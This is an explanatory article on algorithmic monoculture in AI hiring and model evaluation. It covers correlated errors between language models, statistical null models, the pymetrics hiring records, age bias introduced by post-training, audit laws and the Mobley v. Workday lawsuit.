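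The link between accuracy and similar errors may mean that models are becoming more alike as they improve, or it may reflect which questions they miss. Accurate models miss mostly hard questions, and a hard question often has one wrong option that looks right, which can lead different models to the same error. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not account for this.

They also tested what happens when one model marks another's answers, a common way to evaluate models without paying human experts. Each marking model overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked them down for being right where it was wrong. An employer that uses a second model to check the first could therefore miss mistakes that both make.

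### When 20 firms screen the same CVs

In the hiring test, 20 models from five companies rated 60 CVs against each of 30 job descriptions. Kim and colleagues rated some of the same pairings themselves and treated the difference between a model's rating and theirs as the model's error. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. Some of this correlation may come from the human ratings, because an unusual human rating makes every model look wrong in the same direction.

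The researchers then simulated firms that all have the same job description and each interview the quarter of applicants whom their model ranks highest. If n firms decided independently, the share of applicants with no interview would be:

(1 − 0.25)ⁿ

If 20 firms each picked a quarter of applicants independently, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When the firms used randomly chosen models, about 20% got none. If all the firms had used the same model, they would have picked the same quarter of applicants, leaving 75% without an interview. Using different models therefore gave most applicants at least one interview, provided they applied to all 20 firms. It mattered much less whether the firms chose from all the models, from one company's models or from each company's newest.

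The 0.3% is a demanding standard because firms would reach it only if they ignored the CVs. Twenty careful recruiters would also tend to reject the same unqualified people. The 20% includes applicants whom every firm was right to reject, so it does not measure how often applicants are rejected unfairly.

The simulation also lets any number of firms pursue the same applicant, whereas a real firm that loses its first choice makes an offer to someone else. Kim and colleagues therefore ran another simulation, in which 30 firms each hired one of 60 applicants, so sharing a model could change who got which job but not how many people were hired. When all firms used the same model, successful applicants got jobs they liked better because each received more offers to choose from. Firms did worse because they were less likely to hire the applicants whom human raters had scored highest. Firms did best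 with each AI company's newest model, even though those models were more alike than randomly chosen ones.

Applying widely also helped less when firms shared a model. Someone who sent 30 applications was then about twice as likely to get a job as someone who sent one, compared with about seven times as likely when firms ranked applicants at random.

*Monoculture or Multiplicity* (Gorecki and Hardt, 2025) tested a wider range of models and tasks. It compared 50 models, from small open ones to leading commercial ones, on six prediction tasks with four versions of the prompt. The models were similar, but they rarely all decided against the same person. Changing the prompt produced some variety even when every decision-maker used the same model. These results are compatible with the 20% in the hiring simulation. Each simulated firm rejected three quarters of its applicants, which makes rejection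 by all of them much more likely. Also, adding models to a comparison can lower but never raise the share of people whom all of them reject.

### What counts as too much agreement

A figure such as 60% is evidence of monoculture only if independent models would agree less often. A *null model* describes how often models would agree if their answers were linked only by the factors the analyst chooses to allow for. The 33% for HELM comes from a null model in which a model that errs is equally likely to choose any of the wrong options. Bommasani and colleagues applied an independence baseline to hiring data that allows only for each system's rejection rate.

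Jo and colleagues show that the choice of null model can decide the result. In a simple one, two models with accuracies p₁ and p₂ should both be right or both be wrong on this share of questions:

Expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

The formula treats all questions as equally hard. *Item response theory*, a method for analysing exam results, lets difficulty vary:

P(model j answers question i correctly) = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

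Here θⱼ is the ability of model j, and dᵢ is higher for easier questions. The number aᵢ, called discrimination, sets how sharply question i separates strong models from weak ones. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability.

Suppose two unrelated models both have an ability of 0, and all questions have a discrimination of 1. Half the questions are easy, with d = 1, and half are hard, with d = −1. Each model gets 84% of the easy questions and 16% of the hard ones right, so its overall accuracy is 50%. The simple formula predicts that the models will agree on 50% of questions, but they will agree on 0.84² + 0.16², or about 73%, of each half. An analyst who ignored difficulty would therefore find 23 percentage points of excess agreement, even though the models are unrelated.

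Chance events can mislead an analyst in the same way. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The study defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Two forecasters who correctly give an event a 70% chance will both have an error of −0.3 if it happens and 0.7 if it doesn't. Over many such events their errors are perfectly correlated, although neither has made a mistake. Lenders face the same problem when they compare models that predict default, because every model will look wrong about a reliable borrower who unexpectedly loses her job and defaults.

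Jo and colleagues measured how much agreement remains once a null model has explained what it can:

1. They fitted the null model to all the answers, which gave each model a probability of being right on each question.
2. They subtracted that probability from the actual result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A model that missed a question it had an 84% chance of getting right would have a remainder of −0.84.
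3. They calculated the correlation between two models' remainders across all questions. A positive correlation means that the models agree more than the null model predicts.

They also treated each answer option as a separate item, which turned HELM's 14,042 questions into 56,168 items and allowed an especially tempting wrong option to have its own difficulty.

When the null model assumed that every item was equally difficult, the remainders were strongly correlated on both leaderboards, much as in earlier studies. When it allowed difficulty to vary, the correlations shrank substantially, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative. A negative correlation means that two models agree less than the null model predicts, so allowing for difficulty can weaken or even reverse the finding.

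### Why uniform models can look independent

The smaller correlations may mean that there was little monoculture, but the method can also hide monoculture, because the analyst infers difficulty from the models' own mistakes. Ten copies of one model, for example, will all get a question right or all get it wrong. The null model will then treat each question as extremely easy or extremely hard and predict every answer almost perfectly. The remainders will be close to zero, so the ten copies will show no excess agreement.

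Jo and colleagues found a milder form of this on HELM. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the correlations looked like noise. As they added other companies' models, which missed different questions, the estimates of difficulty became less extreme and OpenAI's models began to look alike. They had seen the same pattern in random forests they trained to predict income. They prove that, under certain conditions, a more varied set of models and questions makes the null model's estimates more precise, so monoculture is hardest to measure when it is strongest.

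Adding more factors to the null model does not solve the problem. Jo and colleagues prove that for any pattern of right and wrong answers, however strongly the language models agree, some null model explains the pattern without any link between them. Their proof gives each question a hidden property, the list of language models that answer it correctly, which accounts for all the agreement. No one would use such a null model in practice, but they also prove that the correlations left unexplained approach zero as null models become rich enough to match the data. When they expanded the null model to give each language model more kinds of ability, the unexplained correlations on both leaderboards moved towards zero.

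An analyst measuring how similar models' errors are has to decide which patterns to allow for. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026), for example, places models and questions in a shared space, so that some questions can suit some models better than others. Allowing for that pattern makes sense if it comes from real strengths, such as one model being good at law, but if it comes from models being trained on the same data, allowing for it removes the monoculture the analyst wanted to measure.

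Jo and colleagues recommend the following procedure:

1. Choose a varied set of models and questions, and justify the choice.
2. Decide which kinds of agreement to treat as expected, on the basis of a theory of how models behave and not by looking for the best fit to the data.
3. Repeat the measurement with every reasonable null model. If the results match, the conclusion is defensible.
4. If they differ, look for the cause, for example by checking whether models that agree have the same developer.

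Jo and colleagues then gave each model two abilities instead of one. On Hugging Face, the models formed two clusters that had little to do with overall accuracy or with the subjects they were good at. The clusters corresponded better to the models' developers and families, so they conclude that there is some monoculture on that leaderboard. On HELM, the two abilities merged into one that closely followed accuracy. That could mean that the models have no link beyond ability and difficulty, or that all of them are too alike for the difference to show.

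The right null model depends on what someone wants to know, although the title of the paper *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* could suggest that any answer is as good as another. An applicant whom every firm wrongly rejects is equally badly off whether the models share a flaw or her case is hard. But the cause matters to anyone trying to help her, because more varied models may correct a shared flaw, while a hard case may need more information about her.

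### What measurements of current models support

Recent models from different providers still share many mistakes, and switching providers removes only a small part of the overlap. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured the correlation between the errors of 15 models from nine providers. On a mix of easier benchmarks, the correlation was 0.53 for models from the same provider and 0.46 for models from different ones. On a harder benchmark, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. These figures are not adjusted for question difficulty, but that doesn't matter to an employer who wants a second opinion, because a second model that fails on the same cases is no help, whatever the reason.

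Asking many models and taking the majority answer may not help either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, but the majority answer was right on 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best model. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The paper attributes the majority's lower accuracy to these shared errors, but weak models can also outvote a strong one. In Chen's tests, majority votes among three models were also less accurate on average than the best of the three. Combining different models of similar accuracy worked better, and was about 2.7 percentage points more accurate than combining repeated answers from the best model.

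The figure that matters for systemic rejection is how often all the models fail on the same case, and even a complete set of pairwise correlations between their errors cannot determine it. The example below shows two ways the errors of three models could be distributed across four cases.

| Case | Wrong in arrangement 1 | Wrong in arrangement 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | A and B |
| 2 | A | A and C |
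| 3 | B | B and C |
| 4 | C | None |

In both arrangements, each model is wrong on two cases and any two models are wrong together on exactly one, so every pairwise correlation is zero. But all three models fail together on a quarter of the cases in arrangement 1 and on none in arrangement 2. Chen proves that this ambiguity in pairwise correlations exists for any group of three or more models.

Chen then counted shared failures directly among 67 language models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 failed on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, while a standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% comes from only 17 problems, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

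The format of the questions greatly affected how often all the models failed together. Chen analysed 130 multiple-choice science questions, and at least one of the 52 models tested answered each of them correctly. When Chen removed the options from 79 of these questions and asked for free answers, every model failed on ten of them, or 12.7%. Multiple choice gives each model a chance to guess correctly, and with 52 models at least one usually will. A decision to accept or reject an applicant also has few options, so one model in a large group may well accept her, but she benefits only if she applies to the employer that uses that model.

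It is harder to say how much of the overlap comes from the way companies build their models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) tested 38 models, including GPT-5.6 and a version of Grok, on ten benchmarks. To account for tempting wrong answers, it used the other 36 models to estimate how often each pair's wrong answers to a question would match by chance. On a scale where 0 is this chance level and 1 is the maximum, average excess agreement ranged from 0.09 for the pairs that wrote most differently to 0.17 for the pairs that wrote most similarly.

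Their published formula, however, calculates the chance that both models are wrong from each model's overall error rate, which ignores differences in difficulty between questions. Suppose two unrelated models each miss 70% of the hard half of a benchmark and 10% of the easy half, and that two wrong answers to the same question match half the time. The formula then gives an excess of about 0.12, within the range that Tieman and Markou found.

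Difficulty is less likely to explain the gap between 0.09 and 0.17, because the different pairs answered the same questions and a separate analysis that adjusted for accuracy found the same trend. Tieman and Markou used a compression program to measure how differently two models write. Such a program can shorten two texts more when they share patterns. Differences in the meaning of the models' answers, by contrast, had almost no relation to how often they failed together. An employer could use the compression test to look for a more independent second model, though the study did not check whether choosing models this way leads to better decisions.

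Studies that do adjust for difficulty have reached different results. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) gave 24 small open models the same 500 multiple-choice questions four times, moving the options to new letters each time. One model, Llama-3.2-1B, answered "A" 81% of the time in the original order. This preference made unrelated questions seem to test the same missing knowledge. When Ali counted a question as correct only if the model got it right in all four orders, model ability and question difficulty explained nearly all the remaining agreement. The small excess disappeared when Ali kept only one model from each group of near-duplicates. But the test could easily miss a moderate effect, since in simulations it detected a second skill half as strong as the main one only about a fifth of the time.

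*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found much more similarity. In one group of leading models, the average correlation between scores on 62 tasks was 0.90, and fell only to 0.84 after the study adjusted for each question's average score. That adjustment removes difficulty shared by all the models in the study, but not difficulty specific to this group, which could reflect a shared flaw or just a similar level of ability.

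An experiment can avoid much of this problem by changing a detail that should make no difference. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) asked ten open models from ten providers to choose between two job applicants. The profiles were artificial but based on real career data from 76 occupations. The researchers changed the name and graduation date on one profile to suggest a different race, gender or age, and left everything else the same. They tested each model as a *base model*, which has only learned to predict text, and again after *post-training*, the further training that turns it into a usable assistant.

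All ten base models rejected the same 5.6% of applicants, and all ten post-trained models rejected the same 17.3%. Much of the increase may be harmless, because post-training made the models better at choosing applicants whose skills and experience suited the job, and more accurate models tend to agree. But post-training also made the models 3.6% less likely to call back older applicants, a change that occurred in eight of the ten. The share of applicants rejected by all ten post-trained models ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across groups defined by race, gender and age, and age accounted for most of the difference.

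Because the profiles were otherwise identical, differences in skills cannot explain this gap. The models were small enough to run on a single processor, so the figures may not hold for the largest commercial models. But among the models tested, an older applicant who lost out because of her age would often have faced the same bias at an employer that used another company's model.

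## Applicants rejected everywhere in a deployed hiring system

An employer rarely learns how an applicant it rejected fared elsewhere, but a vendor that screens for many employers has that information. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani and colleagues analysed records from one such vendor, pymetrics, for December 2018 to December 2022. The records cover 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, including banks, manufacturers and technology firms. Under the data agreement, pymetrics could make the researchers delete confidential information but could not block their findings.

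### From a set of games to a recommendation

The pymetrics models judged applicants by how they played online games, not by their CVs:

1. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to tell two sets of players apart. The positive examples were at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role, and the negative examples were random profiles from the pymetrics database.
2. The client sent its applicants to the pymetrics website, where they played 12 or 16 games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism.
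3. Software converted each applicant's play into features. Twelve of the games were the same for every position, and pymetrics reused the results if the applicant tried for another client's job within 330 days.
4. The client's model gave the applicant a score between 0 and 1. A score above 0.5 meant "recommend" and a score below it meant "do not recommend".
5. The client decided whom to interview.

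A low score meant that an applicant's play looked more like a random player's than a current employee's. The training data did not identify anyone who had done the job badly, so a low score did not mean that the applicant played like such people.

On average, the models marked 41.8% of applications "do not recommend." Bommasani and colleagues count each of these as a rejection because the average position drew about 2,400 applications, too many for recruiters to read. They had no data on employers' final decisions, so they could not check how often a recruiter interviewed someone despite a low score.

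### More repeated rejection than independent decisions would produce

Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation at all. Of those who applied to ten, 4% got none. If every position turned down 41.8% of its applicants and the decisions were independent, the shares would be much smaller:

0.418⁴ ≈ 3%

0.418¹⁰ ≈ 0.02%

This is only a rough guide, because some positions are harder to get than others. Suppose half of the applicants apply only to positions that reject 20% of people, and the other half only to positions that reject 63.6%. The average rejection rate is still 41.8%. But if each applicant received four independent decisions, 0.16% of the first half and 16.4% of the second would be rejected all four times, which is about 8% of all applicants.

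Bommasani and colleagues therefore calculated their baseline of independence from each position's own rejection rate:

Expected share rejected everywhere = (1/N) Σᵢ Πⱼ rⱼ

Here N is the number of people who sent a given number of applications, and rⱼ is the rejection rate of position j. For each person i, the product covers the positions she applied to. The actual share was above this baseline for every number of applications, by far more than chance could explain. Both shares fell as people applied to more positions, but the actual share fell more slowly.

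Only 522 applicants sent exactly ten applications, and about 20 of them got no recommendation, so the figure for ten is less reliable than the figure for four. About 35,700 people sent four applications, and some 3,600 of them got no recommendation. Most applicants (84%) applied only once, so we cannot tell from their records whether they would have been rejected for other positions too.

When two employers used the same model, it gave an applicant the same score both times, so some repeated rejection was unavoidable. The researchers found 42 models used by more than one company. But few people applied to two companies with the same model, so most of the overlap came from different models that used the same stored results. Someone who played badly because she was ill would have had those results used in every application she made for almost 11 months.

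The baseline allows for differences between positions but not between people, so some of the excess may come from people who suited few of these jobs. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of applicants' ability or of how well the models predicted success at work, so the 10% and 4% are not rates of wrongful rejection.

### A comparison with invented applicants

To see whether ordinary hiring also produces this pattern, Bommasani and colleagues turned to an experiment by the economists Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*. The economists had sent about 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large American companies and recorded which ones led to a callback. In these data, the share of applicants whom every company ignored or rejected was close to what independent decisions would produce:

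| Applications sent | Applicants | No callback from any company | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,105 | 58.2% | 57.7% |
| 4 | 318 | 28.9% | 33.3% |
| 10 | 124 | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| 15 | 375 | 1.9% | 1.6% |
| 20 | 218 | 0.5% | 0.4% |

A statistical test found no significant difference between the two distributions. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess at pymetrics may be specific to screening by a single vendor. They acknowledge that the two datasets differ in several ways. The companies in the experiment called back about a quarter of applicants, while the pymetrics models recommended more than half. The experiment covered only entry-level jobs in the United States, while pymetrics screened for jobs up to director level in many countries. Some of the 108 companies probably also used screening algorithms, though from various vendors.

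A more serious problem is that the economists designed their applications to be about equally appealing. Bommasani and colleagues then counted two applications as one person's if they shared a name, race, gender, age group and a few other traits, even if other details differed. These invented applicants hardly vary in how well they suit a job. Even 108 recruiters with identical tastes would have had little reason to keep rejecting the same ones, so the close fit to independence is weak evidence of how human recruiters treat real applicants.

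The two baselines also differ. The expected figures in the table match a single rejection rate of about 76% raised to the power of the number of applications, rather than a separate rate for each company. A more informative test would follow the same real people across employers that use different vendors.

### Whether applying more widely would have helped

The pymetrics models always give the same output for the same input, so the researchers could check what would have happened if people had applied elsewhere. They picked 1,000 applicants at random and had pymetrics run their stored results through 495 models. Because pymetrics had changed its systems over the years, it could produce outputs for only 939 of the applicants. None of the 939 was rejected by every model, and the applicant with the fewest recommendations got 52.

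Nobody would apply to all 495 positions, many of which are in other countries or lines of work, so the researchers also made a more realistic calculation. For each person, they collected the models she had faced and any other model that shared at least one applicant with those models. This raised the average number of models per person from 1.23 to 145. They then drew different numbers of models at random from each person's collection. The share of people whom every drawn model rejected first fell below 0.1% at 25 models, compared with 10 if the models' decisions were independent.

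Individual applicants differ widely from that average. If the applicant with 52 recommendations applied to 25 models drawn at random from the 495, there would still be about a 6% chance that none would recommend her. She would have to apply to about 60 to bring that risk below 0.1%. Even then, a recommendation would only put her in the pool that a recruiter considers. If everyone sent more applications, the number of jobs would stay the same.

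In the simulation of CV screening by language models, about a fifth of applicants got no interview from any of 20 firms. But those firms were much more selective than the pymetrics models, which passed 58% of applicants on average.

### Racial gaps that disappear in the average

In the same records, the choice of what to average can hide a gap between groups. American regulators use the *impact ratio*, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. A ratio below 0.8 that is statistically significant counts as *adverse impact* and can lead to an investigation.

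Across all positions, the pymetrics models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. When Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, they found adverse impact against Black applicants at 10.6% of the positions with enough data and against Asian applicants at 5.3%. About 26% of applications from Black people went to positions with adverse impact against them. At equal recommendation rates, the models would have recommended another 11,513 applications from Black people for those positions.

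Averaging across jobs can hide such gaps because they can cancel out. Suppose one job's model recommends 80 of 100 white applicants and 50 of 100 Black applicants, and another job's model does the opposite. Each group has 130 recommendations from 200 applications, so the overall ratio is 1, although the ratio at each job is 0.63. The pymetrics gaps occurred even though the company tried to remove group differences from every model before using it. About 60% of applicants did not state their race, so the true number of affected positions is uncertain, and Bommasani and colleagues expect it to be higher.

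### Older applicants and language models

Unlike a set of games, a CV often reveals an applicant's age through the graduation date. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone and colleagues report that age accounted for most of the unequal exclusion they found. They had ten language models judge 760 pairs of candidates. One candidate in each pair had eight versions, one for each combination of race (Black or white), gender and age (under 35 or over 45). Each model chose between the two candidates 20 times for each version, with their order reversed half of the time.

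Bone and colleagues counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose her in fewer than half of the runs. The overall rates of 5.6% for base models and 17.3% for post-trained ones therefore include people whom one model would have picked. About 1% of candidates would meet this definition if the ten models had firm but unrelated preferences, and about half would if all ten had identical preferences, since one candidate in each pair has to lose.

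The post-trained models excluded 20.1% of older candidates and 14.5% of younger ones. All ten chose older candidates less often, by 1.2 to 12.7 percentage points. Any preference by race or gender tended to favour Black and female candidates slightly.

Post-training made exclusion more unequal by one measure and less unequal by another. Exclusion rates for the eight groups ranged from 2.9% to 8.3% with base models and from 12.2% to 21.7% with post-trained ones. Bone and colleagues conclude that inequality increased, because the gap between the highest and lowest rates grew from 5.4 to 9.5 percentage points. But the ratio of the highest rate to the lowest fell from 2.9 to 1.8. Exclusion became much more common in every group, mostly for reasons other than bias. The average correlation between two models' choices rose by 0.38 after the researchers averaged out race, gender and age, while the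 correlation between the models' demographic biases rose by only 0.09.

A different prompt changed the overall rates greatly. When the models rated one candidate at a time from 1 to 10, the post-trained models excluded between 47% and 55% of each group, and the base models excluded less than 1%. Older candidates again did worse, so their disadvantage is a more reliable finding than any particular rate of exclusion. A real employer's rate would depend on its own prompt and cut-off.

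The developer of one model, Olmo, had published versions from several stages of its post-training, so Bone and colleagues could look for the source of the age bias. The penalty for older candidates rose from 5 to 10 percentage points during *supervised fine-tuning*, the stage in which a model learns from example answers. This stage also brought the largest improvement in matching candidates' skills to the job, so a developer could not skip it without losing that improvement. Detailed results are available for only one model, so it is unclear whether the same stage increases the penalty in the others.

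### What audit rules measure and omit

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, requires employers to have an independent auditor check automated hiring tools for bias. The auditor must calculate impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, but does not have to calculate them by age. A model with the age penalty that Bone and colleagues found could therefore pass the audit.

The law's guidance also allows a vendor to give the auditor past data from several employers. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the city's worked example appears to merge all the data before calculating the ratios. An audit done this way would have missed the racial gaps at individual pymetrics positions.

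Even separate ratios for every position would not reveal systemic rejection, because a group's ratios are the same whether employers reject the same members or different ones. To tell these cases apart, an auditor would have to link each person's results across employers, which the law does not require. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) collects yearly workforce figures from large employers, but these are anonymous totals, so they cannot be linked by person.

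Enforcement is another weakness. Employers have some discretion to decide whether the law covers them, and research cited by Bommasani and colleagues found that this discretion limits the law's effect. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), but an employer that decides the law doesn't cover it may never publish an audit for anyone to challenge.

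The European Union's AI Act classifies systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk, which places extra duties on the companies that make and use them. Bommasani and colleagues say these duties start on August 2, 2026, but the EU has since postponed them to December 2, 2027, as the *National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### Lawsuits against the vendors

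The main US legal test of a shared hiring tool is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He said he had applied for 80 to 100 positions since 2018, according to *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (Mealey's, 2025). Mobley claims that Workday's system for recommending applicants discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday was not the employer for any of these jobs, so he argues that it is liable as the employers' *agent*, meaning that it acted on their behalf. *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (Law and the Workplace, 2025) reports that the court allowed the claims to proceed in July 2024.

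In May 2025 the judge gave preliminary permission for applicants aged 40 or over to join a single nationwide age claim. She reasoned that Mobley had sufficiently alleged a unified policy, the use of Workday's system to score, sort, rank or screen applicants, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). On this view, one case can cover rejections by many separate employers because they share a tool. In June 2026 she also let claims under California law go ahead because Workday has its headquarters there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

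Workday is now trying to break up the group. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and the plaintiffs also want to represent much larger classes of applicants who allege discrimination by race, sex, age or disability. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the judge to reject those classes and to split the age claim into individual cases. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out its arguments:

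- The employers made the decisions, so a court would have to examine each job separately.
- Two different companies built the three disputed features using different data, and each customer chooses whether to switch them on and how to configure them.
- For most of the people who joined the age claim, there is no evidence that any of these features scored them.
- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data that Workday handed over did not include it.

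If the second argument is right, customers of one vendor may not be using the same algorithm. The pymetrics study suggests that there could still be a shared effect, since pymetrics's models also differed from client to client. But those models relied on the same stored game results, and Workday's features may not share data in this way.

Workday also notes that applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features made no difference, because most applications to any employer end in rejection or silence. A useful comparison would need each group's rejection rate for similar applicants and jobs. The judge will hear both motions on March 9, 2027, and has not yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminated against anyone.

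Meanwhile, federal policy has moved against claims based on disparate impact, which do not require proof that anyone meant to discriminate. According to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, a 2025 executive order called for scrutiny of the theory, and a federal memo in June 2026 argued that enforcing it conflicts with Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination. Some states are moving the other way. Mills reports that Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims since October 1, 2026.

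Another case, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, tests whether an AI tool's scores of job applicants count as consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, according to Mills. That law lets people see the reports that companies compile about them and dispute mistakes. If it covers hiring scores, an applicant could challenge an error that affects her applications to several employers without first showing that the tool disadvantages a protected group.

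## What happens to a job market when firms share an algorithm

The pymetrics records show who got a recommendation, but not who got a job. A model can recommend the same person to 20 employers, but she can take only one job, so the other 19 have to hire someone else. Because employers compete for the same people, a shared algorithm can affect the quality of firms' hires in ways that a count of rejections does not reveal. This competition also casts doubt on the idea that monoculture leaves more people out of work.

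### Two firms and one shared ranking

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, studied two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Both firms would value each candidate equally if they knew everything about her, but they have only imperfect rankings. Each firm chooses between two:

- a private ranking by its own recruiters, whose mistakes are unrelated to those of the other firm's recruiters
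- an algorithm's ranking, which is more accurate but identical for every firm that uses it

The firms then hire in random order. Each takes the highest person on its ranking who is still available.

Suppose three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. In the *Mallows model*, one of the models of ranking errors in the paper, the probability of each possible ranking is proportional to:

φ^(−d)

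Here d is the number of pairs of candidates in the wrong order, and φ is the accuracy. With φ = 2, each wrongly ordered pair halves a ranking's probability. Suppose the recruiters have an accuracy of 2 and the algorithm 2.15, so that the recruiters put the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm 59%. From the formula, the average value of the person a firm hires is:

| | Other firm uses recruiters | Other firm uses the algorithm |
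|---|---|---|
| Firm uses recruiters | 1.241 | 1.230 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.272 | 1.233 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it. Each then gets 1.233, but would have got 1.241 if both had kept their recruiters. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which opening a new road can make every driver's journey slower.

The loss falls on whichever firm hires second. When both firms switch to the algorithm, the average value of the first hire rises from 1.43 to 1.47, but that of the second falls from 1.05 to 1.00. The second firm always gets the runner-up on a shared ranking, whereas with its own ranking it gets its first choice unless the other firm has already hired that person. Kleinberg and Raghavan give the example of a committee with two posts to fill. After hiring its top candidate, the committee can either hire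 the runner-up or rank the remaining candidates again the next day. Ranking again helps if, whenever two rankings disagree about who comes first, the top candidate on either one is on average better than that ranking's runner-up.

The general proof works as follows:

1. If the algorithm were only as accurate as the recruiters, a firm whose rival used it would do better with its own recruiters, because their ranking is independent.
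2. If the algorithm were perfect, the same firm would do better with the algorithm.
3. Somewhere in between, the firm is indifferent. At that accuracy, two firms that share the algorithm each do as well as a firm with recruiters whose rival uses the algorithm.
4. The firm with recruiters would do better still if its rival also used recruiters, because a less accurate rival is more likely to leave the best person behind. Two firms with recruiters therefore do better than two with the algorithm.
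5. A slightly more accurate algorithm gives both firms a definite reason to adopt it, and the loss remains.

The loss in the example is just 0.7%, and it occurs only if the algorithm's accuracy is between about 2.14 and 2.22. Below that range, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm would keep its recruiters. Above it, both firms gain by sharing. Kleinberg and Raghavan also calculate small losses. In one case with three firms, each firm gets 0.551 instead of 0.552, and in one with two firms the loss is about 4%. Under another standard model of ranking errors, sharing makes no difference to firms with equally accurate rankings. The loss can be much larger if a bad hire costs a firm more than she produces, because sharing can then turn an overall gain into an overall loss.

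### Many firms and many applicants

In a large market, applicants also choose between offers. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models such a market. Each applicant has a true value v, the same for every firm, but a firm sees only an estimate, v + X, where X is a random error. All firms see the same estimate under monoculture, while under polyculture each firm's estimate has its own independent error. There are fewer jobs than applicants, and applicants' preferences among firms vary at random.

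The model assumes that the market reaches a *stable matching*, in which no firm and applicant would both rather have each other than what they have now. Such a matching works through cutoffs. Each firm makes an offer to everyone whose estimate is above its cutoff, and applicants accept the offer they like best. The firms in the model are alike, so they share one cutoff, at the level that exactly fills the jobs. With m firms, an applicant gets a job if:

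Monoculture: v + X > P_mono

Polyculture: v + max(X₁, …, X_m) > P_poly

Under polyculture, an applicant needs only one high score to get a job, but the cutoff is higher than under monoculture. Suppose all applicants are equally good, half of them get jobs under either system, and each score is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100. Under monoculture the cutoff is 50. With ten independent firms it is 93.3, because the chance that all ten of an applicant's scores fall below that is 0.933¹⁰, or 50%.

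However, they get different jobs. Under monoculture, an applicant with a score above 50 has offers from all ten firms and can take the one she likes best. Under polyculture, her favourite firm makes her an offer only 6.7% of the time. Peng and Garg prove that in their model everyone who gets a job under monoculture gets her first choice. This result could not hold if all applicants wanted the same firm, but in simulations with partly shared tastes, monoculture still gave applicants jobs they liked better on average than polyculture did.

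Firms may prefer polyculture because it can make their hiring more accurate overall. Suppose one applicant is worth 70 points and another 65, and each firm's estimate is off by up to 10 points in either direction, with all errors in that range equally likely. A single estimate could easily put the weaker applicant ahead. With hundreds of firms, though, each applicant is likely to get at least one estimate that is nearly 10 points too high, so their highest estimates will be close to 80 and 75. Because the highest estimate determines who gets a job, the firms together hire almost exactly the best applicants, even though each firm's ranking is poor and the firms share no information. Peng and Garg prove this for *light-tailed* errors, such as normally distributed ones, where huge errors are so rare that the largest of many errors hardly varies. Under monoculture, adding firms does not make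 hiring more accurate.

The result reverses when errors are *heavy-tailed*, which means that huge errors are common enough for the largest of many errors to vary widely in size. Jobs then go to the applicants who happened to receive the largest overestimates. Peng and Garg (2024), in *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets*, prove that as the number of colleges or firms grows, every applicant's chance of a place approaches the same value, regardless of ability. They compare the market to judging students by their best result on many tests instead of their average. In their simulation with 2,000 students and 1,000 places, adding more colleges made selection nearly perfect with light-tailed errors and nearly random with heavy-tailed ones. It made little difference when the errors were between these two types.

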